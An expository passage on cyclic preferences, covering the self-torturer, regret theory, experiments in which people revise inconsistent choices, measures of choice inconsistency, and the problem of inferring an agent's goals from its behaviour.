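When all five premises of the inference hold, a choice cycle reveals a preference cycle. Philosophers and economists have described several agents who seem to have such preferences, but disagree about whether these agents are making a mistake. One way to find out is to show people their own cycles and see how they respond.

### The self-torturer

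The philosopher Warren Quinn published the best-known example in 1990. In Edward's summary, a man is attached to a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0, which is no current, to 1,000, which is the maximum. He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Each day he can move up one setting and receive £10,000, or stay where he is. (In Quinn's original, he can never move back down.)

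On the first day, settings 0 and 1 feel the same to him, so he takes the money. The same reasoning applies every day after that. If sₖ stands for setting k together with k payments of £10,000, he prefers s₁ to s₀, s₂ to s₁, and so on up to s₁₀₀₀. But at s₁₀₀₀ he has £10 million and is in terrible pain, and he would rather have s₀. If he could then pay £10 million and one pound to be free of the device, he would end up where he began, but £1 poorer.

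Unlike the coffee drinker, who was merely indifferent between neighbouring cups, he has a strict preference at every step, because of the payments.

One reply is that at least one of the steps must be a bad bargain. The man would give up £10 million to avoid the pain of setting 1,000, which averages £10,000 for each of the 1,000 steps, or more if he would pay extra. So at least one step must cost him more than he receives. But this reply assumes that each setting has a price for him, which amounts to assuming that he has a utility function, and a defender of the cycle denies that he does.

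A better reply starts from his experience. Suppose he rates his pain from 0 to 10 many times at every setting, in random order. If his average rating is 0 at the bottom and 10 at the top, it rises by an average of 0.01 per setting. Some neighbouring settings must therefore differ in average rating, even if he can't tell them apart side by side. Once he knows this, he can no longer say that moving up never makes a difference to his pain. He could still insist that avoiding any single step is worth less than £10,000, and that avoiding all of them is worth more than £10 million. He would then have a preference cycle that ignorance about the device doesn't explain.

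Quinn's own advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This guides the man's actions but doesn't change his preferences, since he will still want the next £10,000 when he reaches that point.

### Regret

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden set out in 1982, can produce cyclic preferences among three gambles. According to the theory, people compare two gambles by how much they would regret having chosen one rather than the other, for each way things might turn out. A large regret counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives the following example.

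| Gamble | State 1 (40%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Q | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| R | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone might take Q over P to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might take R over Q to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and P over R to avoid getting €9 instead of €24.

These choices follow from a formula in which the utility of a sum of money is its square root. For each state, the formula squares the difference between the two gambles' utilities, keeps the difference's original sign, and multiplies the result by the probability of the state. Squaring gives large differences extra weight.

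| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q against P | −0.536 | +0.680 | −0.076 | +0.068 |
| R against Q | −0.220 | −0.165 | +0.482 | +0.097 |
| P against R | +1.442 | −0.175 | −0.175 | +1.092 |

All three totals are positive, so the agent prefers Q to P, R to Q and P to R. Without the squaring, each total would be a difference in expected utility, and the agent would rank P first, Q second and R last.

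Herweg and colleagues report that 21 of the 100 people in a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden chose in this cycle. That experiment used half these payoffs, in pounds. The cycle runs in the same direction as the one Birnbaum found in Butler and Pogrebna's data.

Regret raises the same problem as Maurice's fear of cowardice. Perhaps €9 after turning down €24 is a worse outcome than €9 after turning down €3, because only the first brings regret. If people's preferences cycle because they dislike feeling regret, the cycle should disappear when they know they will never find out what the other gamble would have paid. If it does, we could count the two as different outcomes and call the inconsistency apparent. If the cycle persists, people are probably judging the gambles partly by the differences between payoffs, and the preferences themselves conflict.

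### A long sequence of pains

In the 1990s the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin constructed cycles from long sequences of experiences, now called spectrum cases. Suppose we rate the intensity of pain from 1 to 100, and start with a year of torture at 100. Ten years at 99 seems worse, and 100 years at 98 seems worse still. Each later experience is one point milder and lasts ten times as long as the one before. The sequence ends with a very slight headache that lasts 10⁹⁹ years. If each option is worse than the one before it, we should prefer the torture to the headache, but many people would choose the headache.

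Rachels and Temkin went further than Quinn and argued that "better than" is itself not transitive. If they are right, an agent that always prefers the better of two options will have cyclic preferences because its judgments are correct.

One reply is that nobody can imagine 10⁹⁹ years, so we shouldn't trust our judgment about the headache. Another accepts that judgment and rejects one of the steps. Suppose the badness of a pain of intensity i that lasts d years is

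i × d/(d + 1),

so that each extra year adds less than the last. The first four options score 50, 90, 97.0 and 96.9. The second is worse than the first and the third is worse than the second, as Rachels and Temkin say, but the fourth is slightly less bad than the third. The headache scores less than 1. This ranking is transitive and it agrees with the judgment that torture is worse than the headache. The price is having to say that 100 years of pain at intensity 98 is worse than 1,000 years at 97, which is hard to believe.

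People may also judge these cases by a rule of thumb like the car buyer's, comparing pains by duration when their intensities are close and by intensity when they are far apart. But it is unclear what other standard we have for comparing pains, so it is also unclear whether the rule leads to mistakes.

### Whether anyone could talk the agent out of it

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has suggested calling behaviour irrational if we could hope to change it by explaining the theory to the person. The essay *Rational choice* turns this idea into a precise definition and concludes that some preference cycles are rational.

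According to the definition, an agent is rational if no series of decisions can lead it to an outcome it would have rejected when choosing from all possible outcomes at once. A party guest, for example, might always take the larger of two amounts of wine, but take exactly one glass if she could choose any amount. Her host offers her one glass and then a second. If she accepts the first she will accept the second, so she ends up with none or two. She can see that something is wrong, and she would welcome an offer to limit her to one glass.

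The essay then describes an agent who resembles a self-torturer with only two steps. The options are nothing, $2 with 1 volt of pain, and $4 with 2 volts. The agent accepts extra pain if the cube root of the extra dollars is at least as large as the number of extra volts. Each single step passes this test, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26, which is more than 1, but the two steps together fail it, because the cube root of 4 is about 1.59, which is less than 2. The agent therefore prefers $2 to nothing, $4 to $2, and nothing to $4.

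Suppose that when all three are available, the agent would be content with either $2 or $4. If it gets one of these, we can point out that it prefers something else when comparing just two options, but it can reply that it was happy to get either. The essay rejects the assumption behind Davidson and colleagues' first objection to Mr. S, that an agent's choices between pairs determine what it should accept from all three. The resulting choices can look strange, but the essay denies that they are irrational ("Odd yes – irrational no"). It deals with money pumps in the same way, since an agent can avoid the loss by asking which outcomes it would accept from everything still available.

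The definition also requires an agent with a cycle of three to be willing to accept at least two of the options when all three are available. Suppose the agent above would accept only the $2 option. We could offer it a choice between two menus, one offering $2 or $4 and the other offering $4 or nothing. It would choose $4 from the first menu and nothing from the second, so it could never get the $2 it wanted.

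The self-torturer has the same problem if he looks at the whole range and decides that setting 150 is the only one he would accept. Given a choice between 150 and 151, he takes 151, so an offer that requires him to make that choice will never leave him at 150. He is irrational by the essay's definition, and he could understand why.

### Endorsed, disowned and dropped

Some people who discover a cycle in their preferences would endorse it. Edward retells an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines choosing between three apartments.

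| | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. She can explain each preference, and she might stand by all three after seeing them together. Another of Edward's examples is a princess who, when choosing between two princes, always picks the likelier winner of a boxing match between them. Prince A has won all ten of his fights with B, B has won all ten of his with C, and C has won all ten of his with A. Her preferences form a cycle because the boxing results do, so checking her reasoning would not remove the cycle.

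Others would reject their cyclic preferences on reflection but be unable to get rid of them. The self-torturer may agree that he ought to stop at 150 and still want the next payment when he gets there, like someone who knows that flying is safer than driving but is still afraid of planes.

Finally, some people would see the cycle as a mistake and drop it. Leonard Savage disliked finding cycles in his own preferences, and after reversing a different kind of preference he wrote, "I have corrected an error."

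Endorsed and disowned cycles are both genuine if the five premises hold, because disapproving of a preference doesn't remove it. A dropped cycle is harder to classify because two explanations would fit the same revised choices. The person may have miscalculated what they preferred, in which case the inconsistency was only apparent, or they may have had cyclic preferences and given them up after thinking about them.

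### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews earlier experiments going back to 1968, when Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed principles of decision theory with business executives for about half an hour and then let them revise their choices. Most of the choices followed the principles either before or after the discussion. But later researchers worried that an experimenter who discusses a principle with people may push them towards it.

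In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose the principles for themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, first saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied automatically or to make the choice themselves. Someone who selected transitivity, then chose A over B and B over C, would be given A rather than C. Any of these decisions could determine their payment, so they had a reason to select only rules they wanted.

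To check whether people simply liked following rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule as a control. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses C over A. Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%.

They then chose from 33 sets of lotteries, many of which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules there. Participants were no better at following the rules they had selected. They broke those rules 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those who selected transitivity, 43% broke it at least once.

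In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their lottery choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table shows what they did, as percentages of the conflicts for each rule. A few responses, such as changing a choice without removing the conflict, fit none of the last three columns.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left both |
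|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
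| Dominance: take a lottery that gives better chances of a high prize at every level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When participants resolved a conflict between a standard rule and their lottery choices by changing only one of the two, they changed the choices 79% of the time. When the conflict was with one of the opposite rules, they changed the choices 36% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the standard rules are mistakes by people's own standards.

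What participants did about the 41 conflicts over transitivity roughly matches the three responses to a cycle. In about 27, they treated their choices as a mistake. In two, they kept the choices and dropped the rule, as someone who endorses a cycle would. In seven, they kept both, which might mean that they disowned the cycle but couldn't get rid of it, or might mean that they were tired. Across all the rules, participants left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last. In another version of the experiment, which charged $1 for choosing without a rule, the share left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

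### Which rules people return to

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis and got the same results, but they had doubts about combining the six rules because rules with more lottery questions and participants with more conflicts counted for more. They reanalysed each rule separately, comparing how often people changed their choices to fit the rule with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. The difference was clear for transitivity and for irrelevant alternatives, the condition Sen's polite dinner guest violates. They found no good evidence that people regarded violations of the other four rules as mistakes.

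For the consistency rule, this may only reflect a lack of data. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with it, more than for any other rule, but so few selected its opposite that only seven conflicts were available for comparison. The result for transitivity is also limited because, as Bayle and colleagues point out, one lottery had a clear advantage in both average payoff and worst outcome in two of the three sets that tested it. People who broke the rule there had probably not been paying attention, and would be glad to correct themselves. They might be less willing to give up a cycle like Thoma's.

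Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, which tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The standard rule was selected by 78% of participants and its opposite by 51%, so at least 29% selected both, even though they contradict each other. Many had presumably not understood the rules. On average, participants resolved 21% of their conflicts with the standard rule by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This difference supports the original finding, but the 21% is well below the figure of about 71% for the standard rule in the laboratory.

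They suggest that people correct violations of simple rules more readily because they can see the violations. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. If so, someone who leaves a conflict alone may not have understood it, so we can't infer that they endorse their choices.

### Giving people a reason to break the rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original experiment made the standard rules look too attractive. It showed each rule next to its opposite, which makes almost any rule seem sensible, and it gave people no reason to break one. They instead tested four rules without opposites, calling them "choice assistants", and used lotteries that give people who want to avoid regret a reason to break the rules. The main analysis covered 237 people in Bonn, who could revise all their choices, including those that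 followed the rules.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting to follow the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up not wanting to follow the rule and still broke it. About 70% of the violations in these two groups were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73%.

Much of the apparent conflict with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had first selected the rule. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the intentional share for transitivity fell to 43%. The restriction excludes people who never wanted the rule, who are the most likely to endorse their cycles.

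The classification also treats inaction unevenly. Someone who breaks a rule and then changes nothing never counts as mistaken, only as intentional if they had declined the rule or unclassifiable if they had selected it. But declining a rule is weak evidence of rejecting it, since people may just like to choose for themselves. Better evidence comes from the 29% of intentional cases in which the person had at first wanted the rule and dropped it after seeing what it required.

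Regret may not be the explanation, at least for cycles. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries in a format that hid which payoffs would occur together. If people were comparing the lotteries state by state, that format should have made cycles less common. Instead, 45% of this group broke transitivity at least once, compared with 28% of the main group.

### Asking for a ranking

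Benjamin and colleagues showed people their cycles without mentioning any rule. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical choices between retirement investment plans. If a student's choices among several plans formed a cycle, the computer displayed the plans together and asked whether the student would like to rank them. The student could tick a box to decline.

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible number at the start of the first session to 5.3% at the end of the second. Students agreed to rank the plans in 73% of cases. When they refused, the most common reason was that they did not know which plan they preferred (46%). Only 15% of refusals were because the plans seemed equally good.

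A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so a student who endorsed a cycle could express this only by refusing to rank the options. The researchers tried to make cycles seem acceptable by having students read, before their first choices, about a game-show winner called Ian Trantivi, who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. About 54% said they could imagine feeling like Ian, but the students' answers were almost unrelated to how many cycles they later made (a correlation of 0.07).

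### What a change of mind shows

People might revise their choices just to please the experimenter. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs that conflicted, so they weren't simply changing whatever they were asked about. They may still have noticed a conflict and assumed the experimenter wanted them to remove it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules have a similar limitation, because a participant who wants to seem sensible will avoid them too.

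In a follow-up, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence rule online with 500 people, who also answered ten questions with tempting wrong answers. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their lottery choices to fit the rule and 17% dropped the rule. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. This gives some reason for concern, since it is what we would expect if some people defer to a rule because they don't trust their own judgment. But the result concerns only one rule, and an especially difficult one.

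Revision could also create a preference that wasn't there before. Reversing any one of the three choices in a cycle leaves a consistent ranking, so transitivity doesn't determine which one to change. Suppose someone really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but uses transitivity to settle the third choice after making the first two. If an experimenter asks first about A and B, then B and C, the person will choose A over C. If the experimenter asks first about B and C, then C and A, the person will choose B over A. The final ranking therefore depends on the order of the questions.

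Some participants described their revisions this way. When students in the Cornell experiment changed choices that conflicted between two presentations of the same decision, they said in 46% of their answers that they had made a mistake when they first chose. In 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that the students came to understand their preferences better, but it could equally mean that their preferences changed.

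If revision reveals a stable preference, people should arrive at the same choices when they go through the process again. The students' initial choices agreed across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their final choices 72.2%. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. This is some evidence that they were moving towards preferences they already had, but the increase is small. The average number of cycles, out of a possible three, also fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but was back up to 0.8 when the students returned a few weeks later. Perhaps they made the same errors again, or perhaps they gave rankings in the first session because they were asked to, and doing so had little effect on what they wanted afterwards.

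A better test would let people say they want to keep a cycle. It would also vary which two choices they see first and ask them again weeks later in a different format. It could also check whether the revised ranking matches the preferences inferred from response times recorded before anyone mentioned a conflict.

### Whether there is a consistent agent inside

All these experiments look for a preference that mistakes may have hidden. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this preference may not exist. They accuse many behavioural economists of picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, then trying to remove the shell's effects to find out what the inner agent wants. But psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent, because the mental processes that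 supposedly distort preferences are the same ones that produce them.

Someone may choose cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Careful thought may not reveal which one they really prefer, because they may know all about both foods, make no error of reasoning, and simply feel more like eating whatever they see first. Correcting mistakes would then not remove the inconsistency. Similarly, the self-torturer can know how every setting feels and how much he will be paid, and reason perfectly, without finding a setting that he prefers to all the others.

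The philosopher Daniel Hausman has replied that economists can usefully attribute a consistent preference to someone without supposing that it exists inside them. In a passage Benjamin and colleagues quote, he describes such a preference as an account of "what matters most to this flesh-and-blood individual", which the person can accept or dispute. He adds that the account is of little use unless we can learn about it from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as a way to do this. They assume that the choices people make with more thought and fewer errors are a better guide to what is good for them.

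This is a reasonable defence of using revised choices to give advice. A pension adviser whose client has thought about three plans and ranked them has good reason to follow the ranking, even if the client had no ranking the day before. The ranking is less useful for explaining the client's original choices. If those choices formed a cycle, and the client settled on a ranking only because the adviser asked for one, the ranking describes what the client wants now, but the earlier preferences may still have been cyclic.

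The objection also does not show that every cycle is genuine. When people bet on which of two cities is larger, we can check their choices against the facts, so we can call their cycles mistakes without imagining a rational agent inside them. The objection is strongest for choices like Thoma's apartments, where the only standard is what the person cares about. If that person ranked the apartments one way after a long walk and another way after talking to a friend, more reflection would not show which ranking they had held all along.

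## Inferring goals from inconsistent choices

Observers often have to judge what an agent wants without knowing why its choices conflict. An economist may have two years of a family's supermarket receipts but no way to ask the family to reconsider its choices. A program that recommends films has only a record of what someone watched. Some observers measure the conflict and others try to remove or explain it, but all need assumptions about the agent that they cannot infer from its choices.

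### How large the conflict is

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) describes a shopper who buys two goods twice, at different prices. The purchases are shown below, scaled up to whole pieces of fruit.

| | Apple price | Pear price | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $0.50 | $1.00 | 4 apples, 8 pears | $10 | $5 |
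| Friday | $1.00 | $0.50 | 10 apples | $10 | $8 |

On Monday she could have bought Friday's basket for $5, so she apparently prefers Monday's. But on Friday she could have bought Monday's basket for $8, so she apparently has the opposite preference too. If more fruit is always better for her, no utility function fits both purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures how much of this evidence an observer must ignore to remove the conflict. Suppose we infer a preference only when the rejected basket cost less than a fraction e of what she spent. At e = 1, both purchases count, and they conflict. At e = 0.8, Friday's purchase stops counting, because Monday's basket would have cost exactly 80% of what she spent that day. Any higher value of e brings the conflict back, so her index is 0.8, compared with 1 for a consistent shopper.

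Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead measured how much a trader could make from the conflict. The trader buys Monday's basket at Friday's prices for $8 and Friday's basket at Monday's prices for $5, then sells her each one for the $10 she was willing to pay. The profit is $7 out of the $20 she spent, so the money pump index is 0.35. Longer cycles work the same way. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives a cycle of three purchases that cost $11, $9 and $15. At each purchase, the next basket in the cycle would have been cheaper, by $3, $1 and $3 respectively, so the index is 7/35, or 0.2.

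Afriat's index depends on the weakest link in a cycle, whereas the money pump index adds up all the links, so the two can give very different results. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which some rejected baskets cost exactly as much as the chosen ones. Afriat's index is 1, as it would be for a consistent shopper, but the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 1, its worst possible value.

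Researchers often say an Afriat index of 0.8 means the shopper wasted 20% of her income. Echenique objects that spending is wasted only if the shopper could have achieved the same thing for less, and no utility function describes what this shopper achieved. If she only wanted to own both baskets, she could have bought each one on the day she bought the other and saved 35%.

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester proposed an index that doesn't need prices. For each possible ranking of the options, they count how many available options rank above the one chosen in each choice. Choosing the second-best option counts as 1, and choosing the worst of ten as 9. They then find the ranking with the lowest average count. That average is the swaps index, and that ranking is their best estimate of what the agent wants.

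Suppose an agent chooses ten times between each pair of three options, A, B and C. It chooses A over B nine times, B over C eight times and C over A six times.

| Ranking, best to worst | Choices that disagree with it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 + 1 + 8 = 13 |
| B, C, A | 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 |
| A, C, B | 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 |
| B, A, C | 9 + 6 + 2 = 17 |
| C, B, A | 8 + 9 + 4 = 21 |

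The ranking A, B, C disagrees with the fewest choices, so the swaps index is 9/30, or 0.3.

### One score, many causes

A preference cycle would fit these choices better than any ranking does. If the agent really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, only seven of the 30 choices are mistakes. The swaps index excludes this possibility because it compares the choices only with transitive rankings. The same 30 choices could also come from an agent that ranks A first but often misjudges how it compares with C, or from an agent that treats C as a different option when the alternative is A.

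Afriat's index is no better at identifying causes. Echenique imagines two shoppers who share the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8, even though Alice is much more stable.

Echenique and colleagues applied their money pump index to the food purchases of 494 American households over two years. Of these, 396 made inconsistent purchases at some point, but the typical index was only about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. The researchers could not rule out that all the households were consistent and that the apparent inconsistencies came from small errors in the recorded prices, which were shelf prices and not always what people paid. But they acknowledge that their test tends to miss real inconsistencies, so this result doesn't show that the households were consistent.

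If the indices measured a general ability to choose well, people who scored high in one setting should also score high in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, who also made 22 investment decisions in an experiment. Their supermarket and experimental scores were uncorrelated on all four indices. Scores on different tasks within an experiment were moderately correlated. Consistency in the supermarket varied with factors such as seasons and discounts, while consistency in the experiment depended partly on learning and rules of thumb. A low score could therefore have different causes in the two settings.

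### Repairing a cyclic ranking

An observer who needs a ranking can try to repair the one the choices suggest. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* represents each preference as an arrow from one option to another and looks for the consistent ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. This method gives no single answer for a cycle of three options, because reversing any one preference removes the cycle and each reversal leaves a different option on top.

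Larger sets of options can have a unique smallest repair, but that repair may still be wrong. For example, the car buyer chooses the cheaper car when prices differ by at least $1,000 and the safer one otherwise. Suppose again that she would value a safety star at $600 if she thought it through.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,800 | $18,300 | $17,700 |
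| Safety rating | 5 stars | 3.5 stars | 2 stars | 0.5 stars |

She values the cars in the order A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Her rule leads her to choose the car she values more in four of the six pairs, including C over D. But it makes her choose D over both A and B, because D is more than $1,000 cheaper than either. The only single change that would make her choices consistent is to reverse her choice of C over D. That would give the ranking D, A, B, C, which puts the car she values least first, and it would change a choice that matched her valuation.

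The swaps index would select the same ranking if she faced each pair equally often. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers the true ranking when, for any two options, the agent chooses the better one more often than the worse one from the sets that contain both. Many models of random error meet this condition. The car buyer doesn't meet it, because her errors are systematic, and neither does someone who often fails to notice the best option. Lu and Netzer extended the method to ordinary consumer purchases and found that some models of imperfect choice meet the corresponding condition and others don't.

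### A goal and a way of pursuing it

To correct the car buyer's choices, an observer has to know both what she wants and how she goes about getting it, because her choices depend on both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot separate the two without further assumptions, however much behaviour they see.

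Suppose an agent can make only three trades in its life: A for C, C for B, and B for A, at 1 coin each. It makes all three. Each row of this table explains everything it does.

| What it wants | How it pursues this |
|---|---|
| To keep its coins | Sensibly, except that it judges each swap in isolation |
| To lose its coins | Perfectly |
| To keep its coins | By always doing whatever serves this goal worst |
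| To make exactly these three swaps | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By accepting every offer out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p is any method, good or bad, for turning a goal into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The pair fits the agent if

p(R) = π.

Every goal can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour π, because some planner produces π whatever goal it is given. We saw earlier that any behaviour fits at least one utility function if the agent pursues it perfectly, but if the agent may also pursue its goal badly, the behaviour fits every goal.

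The opposite of the right goal fits too. Let −R be the goal with all its numbers reversed, and let −p be the planner that treats any goal as if it were the reverse, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

An agent that perfectly pursues a goal behaves identically to one that perfectly opposes the reverse of that goal. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so watching the agent for longer cannot help tell the two apart.

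### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this preference to pairs consisting of a goal and a procedure for choosing actions given that goal. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that preferring simplicity favours the wrong pairs.

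In the simplest pair that fits the agent, applying the planner to the goal gives the agent's whole policy, so a slightly longer program can write out that policy. A few more lines can turn the policy into a goal like Shah's, which rewards only what the agent would do anyway, and add the planner "take the action with the highest reward now". This uninformative pair also fits the agent, and its program is longer than the shortest possible one by at most a small constant. The same is true of the pair with no goal. Reversing both the planner and the goal adds only two minus signs, so the pair with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original.

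A sensible account of a person would be longer because it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what that person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information isn't in the behaviour, because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as a mistake. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The constants also depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account had a one-letter name. But the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, and is enough to show that an observer cannot use simplicity to decide whether to help an agent keep its coins or lose them.

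We also can't choose between the pairs by testing which one predicts the next choice, though that test helped with Maurice and Herb, because all the pairs predict the same choices. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, no data can change the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions, and either theory works equally well for prediction. But the choice between them matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the agent, since a helper who thinks the agent wants to lose its coins will take them away.

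### Assumptions that might help

People often agree when they judge one another's goals, so they must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer someone's goals.

We could try looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has them, and Alice stays in. She may be staying in because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. She may also be doing it because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. If we could see that she calculates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are above one half, we would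 conclude that she wants the money. However, we would first need to know that some process in her brain represents her chance of winning, which is itself an interpretation.

We could also watch Alice play after she has seen Bob's cards. If she folds whenever she would lose, she probably wants money. This inference assumes that people are better at getting what they want when they know more. We make the same assumption when we expect a calculator, more time and a friend's explanation to lead the car buyer towards the ranking she wanted all along. It would be false for an agent that perfectly opposes its own goal, because knowing more would make that agent better at defeating itself. The assumption is very plausible for people and for most things we would call agents, but the observer still has to add it to what the behaviour shows.

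### Inferring goals and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show what an observer can learn by assuming that an agent has only a few specific failings. Their program considers many possible agents, which differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how randomly they act and how easily they give in to temptation. It then calculates how probable each one is, given what the observer saw:

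P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent).

To represent temptation, the program divides the value of anything that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means a more impatient agent. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 15. When the doughnut shop is five steps away and the café seven, the doughnut is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the meal 15/8, or about 1.9, so the agent sets off for the café. But its route passes the doughnut shop. At the door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal, two steps further on, is worth 15/3, or 5, so the agent goes in. A more self-aware agent with the same tastes would take a longer route to avoid the shop.

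In one example, an agent eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the longer route to get there. A program that treats every departure from the best choice as random noise infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and must count the café visit as an error. A program that allows for temptation gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who wants to avoid the doughnuts. This probability rises if the program starts with a lower probability of very random behaviour.

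Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the café. This is close to the program's 59%, but with so few people it is indistinguishable from an even split. The result still suggests that many people don't simply assume that someone prefers what they choose most often.

Two other experiments asked people to explain single trips. Among 120 people who already had evidence that the agent liked the café, the highest-rated explanations were that it had given in to temptation or had avoided it. Others, who had no such evidence and didn't know what the agent believed, more often thought that it was unaware of a nearer doughnut shop or liked the further one better. The program also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation fits the path only if the agent likes the café more than the doughnuts by just the right amount.

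The program avoids the problem of opposite goals because it considers only agents that don't work against themselves. It also assumes that what an agent wants is what it would choose if delay made no difference. Someone who thinks a person outside a doughnut shop really does want a doughnut would infer a different goal from the same walk. People's agreement with the program shows that they share some of its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. This is related to the objection that there may be no consistent agent inside the person. Evans and colleagues themselves say that researchers need standards other than human judgement.

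### Keeping only what choice never contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available, which avoids guessing at hidden goals. If someone chooses tea over coffee on some days and coffee over tea on others, the two stay unranked. They show that any rule that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule the agent's choices.

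Three choices between pairs can still form a cycle under this rule, but the cycle disappears if the observer also sees a choice from all three options. Suppose the rule ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. Whichever option the agent chooses from the full set, one that supposedly ranks higher was available, so at least one of the three rankings is false. The same argument works for any number of options, provided the observer has seen a choice from every possible set.

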